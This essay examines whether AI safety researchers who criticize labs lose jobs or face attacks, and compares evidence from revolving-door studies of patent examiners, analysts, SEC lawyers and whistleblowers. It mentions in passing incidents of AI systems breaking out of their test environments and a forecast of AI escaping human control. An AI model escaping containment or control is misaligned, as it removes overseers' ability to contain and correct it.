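Still, they spoke when Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many people took Hubinger's post for either a disastrous blunder or deliberate fear marketing. If it was a blunder, Anthropic had a strong motive to punish him, and nothing suggests that it did. But if frightening the public helps to sell shares, his freedom to post is much weaker evidence that the company tolerates criticism.

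### Attention and attacks

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the day after he resigned. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) notes that he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive beforehand and had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday. Wired and Time interviewed him, and he appeared on Megyn Kelly's show.

The attacks began almost as quickly. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting". He answered that the word was "kind of insane", because the companies' chief executives had publicly said similar things. The Fortune commentary complained that he offered no remedy beyond urging other researchers to speak up. On another occasion, he did suggest a temporary ban on making models more capable if companies and governments couldn't agree to slow down, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026).

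Goertzel attacked Coxon's background. He pointed out that in 2021 Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. He also wrote that Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, but admitted that the exact figure was "online gossip". Goertzel concluded that Coxon had been an effective altruist before he worked on AI and that his resignation was part of an organized media campaign, though he granted that Coxon seemed sincere.

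Even if all these details are right, they would show only that Coxon worried about the long-term future before he joined a lab. He could still have quit because of what he saw there.

Another accusation was that a public relations firm had been booking Coxon's interviews. The media company Pirate Wires made the claim, citing unnamed sources, and SmokingJoe (2026) reposted it in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Coxon had earlier said he wasn't working with any outside organization, and he doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the claim. Hiring a publicist wouldn't make his warning less accurate, but a false denial would give people a reason to trust him less.

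None of these attacks came from Anthropic, and Coxon is not known to have lost a job because of them. He had said he was leaving the industry altogether, so he had no lab job at risk.

### Who can afford to speak

Curi attributes the freedom of people like Hubinger to how hard they are to replace. The most sought-after researchers get very high pay, favorable terms for their shares, and loose rules about what they may post, including attacks on rival labs. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

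The researchers seem to have used this leverage. They complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Its employees say they helped change its attitude to regulation. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company, though a White House official called it an incredible partner.

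Curi also reports that executives had other reasons to change course, such as a political backlash and the expectation that some regulation was coming anyway. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's policy positions ultimately depend on how quickly the technology is advancing. So the researchers may be getting credit for decisions the companies would have made without them.

This leverage may be worth little to a junior outsider. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab would pay $100,000 to avoid hiring a critic. It would still hire a star critic worth $5 million more to it than the next-best candidate, but not a critic who recently graduated and is worth only $20,000 more. The star's hiring shows only that the lab would pay less than $5 million to avoid hiring a critic, which tells the graduate almost nothing about their own chances.

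Senior researchers could still help her indirectly. They often interview candidates, and someone who criticizes his own employer online is unlikely to reject an applicant for holding the same opinion. If managers overruled him because of her essay, he might complain, and the lab would have to consider his annoyance too. But this helps her only if he learns why she was rejected and has enough influence for his complaint to matter. The firings at OpenAI in October 2026 may have made some of these researchers more careful.

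### What critics gain

Criticism has brought some people money, influence and new jobs. Gebru started the DAIR Institute a year after leaving Google, with $3.7 million from foundations. Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of how AI might escape human control, which Vice President JD Vance said he had read. Coxon told Wired that he might write something similar, or work for an auditing or transparency agency. Pearl had little doubt that he had more choices than a week earlier.

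Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, promotes independent audits of AI companies. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million from donors including Coefficient Giving, and some current and former lab employees had also contributed. This is evidence against the fear that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, punishes people who criticize labs. But proposing audits is much milder criticism than calling a company reckless, so harsher critics can't assume they would get the same support.

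Some critics have also influenced laws, or at least been heard by lawmakers. Calvin's organization worked on SB 53, which California passed. In May 2019, four months after Buolamwini and Raji published their audit of Amazon, San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition, and Buolamwini testified before Congress. Many civil liberties groups were also campaigning for such bans, so the audit alone doesn't explain San Francisco's.

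After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, so Coxon may have given him an opportunity to propose the legislation more than the idea for it. Coxon was due to testify to the New York City Council on October 5, alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited him while the council was considering a package of AI bills.

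These rewards are very uneven. If one critic in a hundred raises $5 million for a new institute and the rest raise nothing, the average critic raises $50,000, but the typical critic raises nothing. A doctoral student deciding whether to publish can't count on raising such money.

She can't do much to improve her odds either. Coxon attributed the response to his posts mainly to timing, since they followed a series of incidents in which AI systems had broken out of their test environments. Pearl pointed out that Coxon revealed no secrets and that others had been saying much the same thing. The attention may also encourage the wrong kind of criticism, because frightening predictions spread further than careful complaints about missing test results.

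### Why unknown critics may fare differently

Many of the people in the table had financial security or good job prospects. Marcus had sold a company to Uber and retired from a professorship before he publicly criticized Midjourney. Toner already had her job at Georgetown, and Leike had skills that several companies wanted. A graduate student with one published paper and a visa that depends on her employer has much less protection.

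Fame also protects critics. A lab that rejected Buolamwini because of her audits would have to expect reporters to ask why, but if it rejected an unknown student for the same reason, probably nobody outside the hiring committee would find out.

Unknown critics are less likely to be subpoenaed or to face a hostile article about their scholarships. The well-known cases may therefore make legal trouble and public attacks look more common than they are for most critics, and they provide very little evidence about lost jobs.

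How critics become known also distorts the picture. Gebru and Mitchell became famous partly because Google pushed them out, and Brundage drew attention partly because he founded something. Nobody has a reason to write about a critic whose career became slightly worse, with a less interesting job and fewer invitations. A list of famous critics would look the same whether such people were rare or very common.

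A better study would choose its subjects before anyone knows how their careers turn out. Researchers could take everyone who finished a training program such as MATS in a given year, record who had publicly criticized a lab by then, and check five years later who had applied to labs and what had happened. Most such studies would be too small to detect a modest penalty, but a couple of dozen strong applicants might be enough to reveal a complete ban on critics.

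## What studies of other professions have measured

Nobody records which AI researchers judged which labs and which of them the labs later hired, but some other professions have such records. The US patent office, for example, publishes the name of the examiner who decided each application, and its lists of licensed patent practitioners show where former examiners went to work. Economists have used records like these to compare people who joined a company they had judged with colleagues who judged the same company and never joined it, a comparison that the careers of eighteen well-known critics can't provide.

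### Favor-seeking and skill-signaling

Economists use the term *revolving door* for the movement of staff between watchdogs and the companies they watch. They have two main hypotheses about how the hope of a company job affects the work of watchdog staff. The *favor-seeking* hypothesis is that staff go easy on a company because they want it to hire them. The *skill-signaling* hypothesis is that they work harder and judge more strictly, because employers pay for expertise and tough work is a good way to show it.

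Suppose an outside researcher wants to work at Anthropic. If she mainly seeks the company's favor, she will criticize it less than equally well-informed colleagues do, especially when it is hiring. If she mainly wants to demonstrate her skill, she will test its models more rigorously than they do and publish what she finds. She could also do both, by reporting a serious flaw in a model publicly without mentioning that the company's managers had ignored it.

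### Patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence of favor-seeking. The study linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. These firms file applications for inventors and pay much better than the patent office. The office assigns applications almost at random among examiners in the same narrow technical field, so an examiner can't easily choose strong applications from a firm she likes.

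Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 more per hundred applications. The higher estimate comes from comparing these examiners with similar ones. The lower estimate also compares each examiner's decisions about the future employer with their decisions about other firms.

An examiner might simply admire a firm's work and want to join it for that reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann checked this in several ways:

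- Examiners were also more lenient toward firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, granting them 6.2% to 11% more patents. Those firms never hired them but might have.
- The extra leniency toward future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.
- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they were also more likely to take jobs. Examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't.
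- Later patents cited the patents granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that those inventions were weaker.

Admiration can't easily explain why leniency rises and falls with the job market. But the study doesn't show that anyone made a deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann think leniency doesn't require one. People may just avoid annoying someone they will soon ask for a job.

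The examiners who left may have judged well except when a possible employer was involved, since later patents cited their grants 6% to 9% more often than their colleagues' grants.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Their analysts often move to the companies and banks whose debts they rated. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) quotes former congressman Barney Frank as saying that it goes against human nature to criticize a company and then hope it hires you.

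Kempf followed 245 Moody's analysts who rated complex debt products between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later adjusted the ratings, and Kempf used those adjustments to measure each analyst's accuracy. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. Analysts also seem to have worked harder when such jobs were easier to get. Kempf estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in an analyst's chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

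Analysts' optimism about a bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire them, but being optimistic in general didn't help. This finding rests on only about 32 analysts, the 13% of the sample who joined a prestigious bank whose deals they had rated.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found the same kind of targeted favor. They compared analysts' ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not of the other companies they rated. The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. The comparison can't fully rule out that an analyst applied to a company because they had come to think well of it.

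### Stock analysts

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, usually for brokerage houses that make money when investors buy shares. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked roughly 12,000 of them at about 600 houses from 1983 to 2000. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were usually more optimistic than their peers were 90% more likely to move up to a prestigious house and 38% less likely to move down.

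Accuracy also helped analysts' careers. Extremely accurate analysts were 52% more likely to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were 62% more likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less for stocks that an analyst's own firm was helping to sell and during the stock boom of the late 1990s.

Hong and Kubik couldn't observe pay, so they treated a move to a more prestigious brokerage house as a promotion. The percentages are also relative, so a 90% increase would raise a 5% chance of such a move to only 9.5%. Brokerage houses also had a commercial reason to favor optimism, apart from any concern about offending the companies their analysts covered.

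Managers at a rating agency may also dislike bad news. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Accurate analysts who weren't too negative were about twice as likely to get promoted.

Favors can also be hard to spot. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* reports that analysts who covered a bank they might one day work for made relatively optimistic forecasts early in the year and relatively pessimistic ones at the end. A low final forecast is easier for the bank to beat, but a reader who saw only that forecast might have taken the analyst for a tough critic. The paper also reports that analysts who followed this pattern more were more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation.

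### Lawyers at the SEC

The best evidence for skill-signaling comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms, some of which specialize in defending companies against the SEC.

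deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for private practice had won higher damages than those who didn't, but were no more likely to have referred a case for criminal prosecution or to have charged the company's chief executive personally. If the firms that hired them had wanted lawyers who had done them favors, those lawyers should have been lenient.

The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms with many SEC cases. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined one at the 75th percentile of specialization had won 28% more in damages. Their cases were 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings, and they were 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive. So the firms with the most SEC cases hired lawyers who had been unusually hard on companies like the firms' clients.

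These lawyers may have been more talented rather than more motivated by the prospect of a job, although the results held when deHaan and colleagues took account of education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving. The distinction hardly matters to someone worried about being blacklisted, because a tough record didn't keep these lawyers out of good jobs on the other side.

On some measures, however, lawyers were more lenient if they were based in Washington and went to specialist firms, or if they joined specialist firms with many former SEC staff. People who know each other well may have more opportunities to exchange favors, which is a reason for caution in a field as closely connected as AI safety.

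A more serious weakness is that the study includes only cases the SEC filed, and the biggest favor might be not filing one. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, raised a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of such favors in cases with heavy media coverage, which the SEC can't easily drop, and found none. But they had no data on investigations that ended without charges. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on whether departing staff have weakened the SEC inconclusive.

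The SEC and patent studies don't necessarily conflict. An SEC lawyer can be tough on an accused company without attacking the law firm that may hire him, but a patent examiner who rejects an application may be rejecting one from a firm she wants to join. Kempf's analysts show both patterns, since a person can build a reputation for rigor and still make an exception for one favorite employer.

### People who expose fraud

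Studies of whistleblowers measure what happens to people after they make damaging accusations. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of the frauds, and in 37% of those cases the employee hid their identity. Among those whose names became known, 82% (about 14 of 17) lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

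The sample is very small, and it leaves out employees whose companies listened and quietly fixed the problem. Some employees may also have exposed the fraud in revenge after being fired. But the people who expected the worst treatment probably kept quiet, so the true risk could be higher.

Outsiders fared differently, and they are a better comparison for outside AI researchers. According to *Who Blows the Whistle*, 18% of the journalists who exposed a fraud were promoted within a year, compared with 10% of journalists in similar jobs, and none was demoted. Financial analysts who exposed fraud were no more likely to move up than others covering the same company, but they were less likely to move down. As with AI critics, the people who spoke up tended to be those whose careers could withstand the risk. Half of the analysts who exposed fraud already ranked among the stars of their profession,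 compared with about 10% of the others.

Auditors did worse. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in another way. Unlike journalists, auditors usually get their business from the companies they examine. In AI, a group such as METR resembles an auditor more than a professor with a newsletter does, because it needs a lab's cooperation to test the lab's models.

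A newer study found less bleak outcomes in employees' later careers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act, which rewards those who expose fraud against the US government. More than a third of the employees said their company had fired them, and only 21% of the cases involved no retaliation. But of 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, 52% had moved to a job at least as good as the old one.

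Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex, similar age and similar position. Over the next ten years, the whistleblowers' income was about 7% to 9% lower, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The expected reward of about $140,000 is more than twice the total loss over that period, but AI researchers who criticize a lab usually get no reward. The study estimated each person's income from the median in their neighborhood, so a whistleblower who took a large pay cut but didn't move would appear to have lost nothing. The retaliation figures come from people who were suing the company.

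An experiment with accountants came closer to testing young AI researchers' main fear, that a new employer will reject them. In *Stuck between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2021), accounting professionals rated a job candidate before and after learning that the person had once been a whistleblower. They became less willing to recommend a strong candidate, even though the candidate had never exposed them. People may act differently when filling a real vacancy, but the result suggests that employers can penalize whistleblowers even when they have no grudge against them.

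### Fear and silence at work

According to the CFA Institute, a 2011 survey of American workers found that 45% had seen wrongdoing at work and 65% of those had reported it. Of the people who reported it, 22% said they had suffered retaliation, while 46% of those who kept quiet gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

Of 1,000 such workers, about 64 would have reported wrongdoing and suffered retaliation, and about 72 would have kept quiet at least partly out of fear. The silent workers may have had harsher bosses than those who spoke up, so we can't infer that they were too pessimistic.

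Changes in the law allow a better test of whether people are holding back. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* reports that mentions of harassment in workers' online reviews of employers rose 24% after new laws restricted non-disclosure agreements. The sections on an employer's bad points grew about 8% longer, while those on its good points stayed the same length. Reviewers also hid their identities less. By contrast, most former OpenAI staff stayed silent after the company released them from their non-disparagement agreements in 2024. But an anonymous review of an employer takes a few minutes and draws much less attention to the writer than publicly criticizing OpenAI would.

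### How far the findings apply to AI

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) points out that the effects of the revolving door vary even among government agencies. AI research differs from all these professions in at least four important ways.

Favor-seeking is more likely among AI researchers than among patent examiners or Kempf's analysts because there are only a handful of frontier labs. Patent examiners can apply to many law firms, but a researcher who offends one lab may lose a large part of the expected value of a future lab job. Kempf's analysts could flatter one bank and still be candid about most others. A researcher who would happily join any of three leading labs has few others left to criticize. The difference is smaller for researchers who would be just as happy at a university or nonprofit.

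Law firms see a patent examiner's name on the cover sheet of every decision, but few other people look, whereas anyone can find a critical essay about a lab years later. This visibility gives a researcher more reason to avoid offending a lab, but also a better chance to impress one with her skill. Other people can repeat a test that exposes a flaw in a model, just as they can compare a credit rating with what happened to the debt, but they can't easily check a claim that a lab's leaders are dishonest. The chance to show skill should therefore encourage technical criticism much more than criticism of a company's conduct.

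An examiner has to decide every application, and a law firm expects some rejections. An outside AI researcher can stay silent, so a lab knows that any criticism she makes is her choice. Researchers seeking a lab's favor would therefore often stay silent, which deHaan and colleagues couldn't observe at the SEC. The findings apply best to staff at METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute, whose job is to test models and report the results.

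A lab may welcome criticism of its competitors, and Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of publicly criticizing OpenAI. The credit-rating studies suggest that people mainly protect the employer they hope to join. Rivalry between labs could therefore preserve a lot of criticism but make it less trustworthy, because critics would be harder on the rivals of the lab they hope to join.

The percentages from studies of patents or credit ratings are poor estimates of what happens in AI, but researchers could use the same methods to find out.

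### A study of AI researchers

Labs publish a safety report with most major models, which gives everyone in the field the same thing to judge at the same time. A study could collect

- public reactions to each report, from papers, LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, X and evaluators' websites;
- researchers' careers, from LinkedIn profiles, the affiliations on their papers and alumni pages of programs such as MATS;
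- the timing and location of lab hiring, from archived job advertisements and news of office openings.

Readers who didn't know the author's name or later career would score how favorable each reaction was, with the lab's name removed where possible. Suppose the reactions of researchers who later joined Lab A averaged 7 out of 10 for its reports and 5 for other labs' reports, while the reactions of researchers who never joined a lab averaged 6 for Lab A and 5 for the others. The future employees would then have favored Lab A by an extra (7 − 5) − (6 − 5), or one point.

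This alone wouldn't show favor-seeking, because people who sincerely admire a lab tend to praise it and apply there. The problem is worse than in the patent study, since law firms are much alike and AI labs differ in ways that safety researchers care about. The timing of hiring would help. OpenAI leased a much larger London office in April 2026, so the study could check whether London researchers became gentler toward OpenAI than researchers in cities where it wasn't expanding. Their honest opinions should have changed by about the same amount in both places. (If Londoners did become gentler, they might also have been sparing new friends at the company.)

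The study could measure silence by recording when people who had commented on several earlier safety reports skipped one. If they stopped commenting on their future employer a year before joining but kept commenting on its rivals, lack of time would be an unlikely explanation.

The study would be small but feasible. If favorable reactions rose from 65% to 75%, about as large an effect as in the patent office, the study would need roughly 330 reactions to future employers and 330 comparable ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A hundred future lab employees with three or four reactions each would supply the first 330. In practice the study would need more, because one person's reactions tend to resemble each other.

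It would still measure only whether researchers hold back, not whether labs penalize those who don't. A study of penalties could adapt the accountants' experiment by asking people who interview candidates for labs to rate invented applications. Some applications would include an essay criticizing the interviewer's lab, some an equally good essay criticizing a rival, and some a technical essay that criticized nobody. Each interviewer should see only one version, since anyone who saw all three would guess the purpose and might try to look fair.
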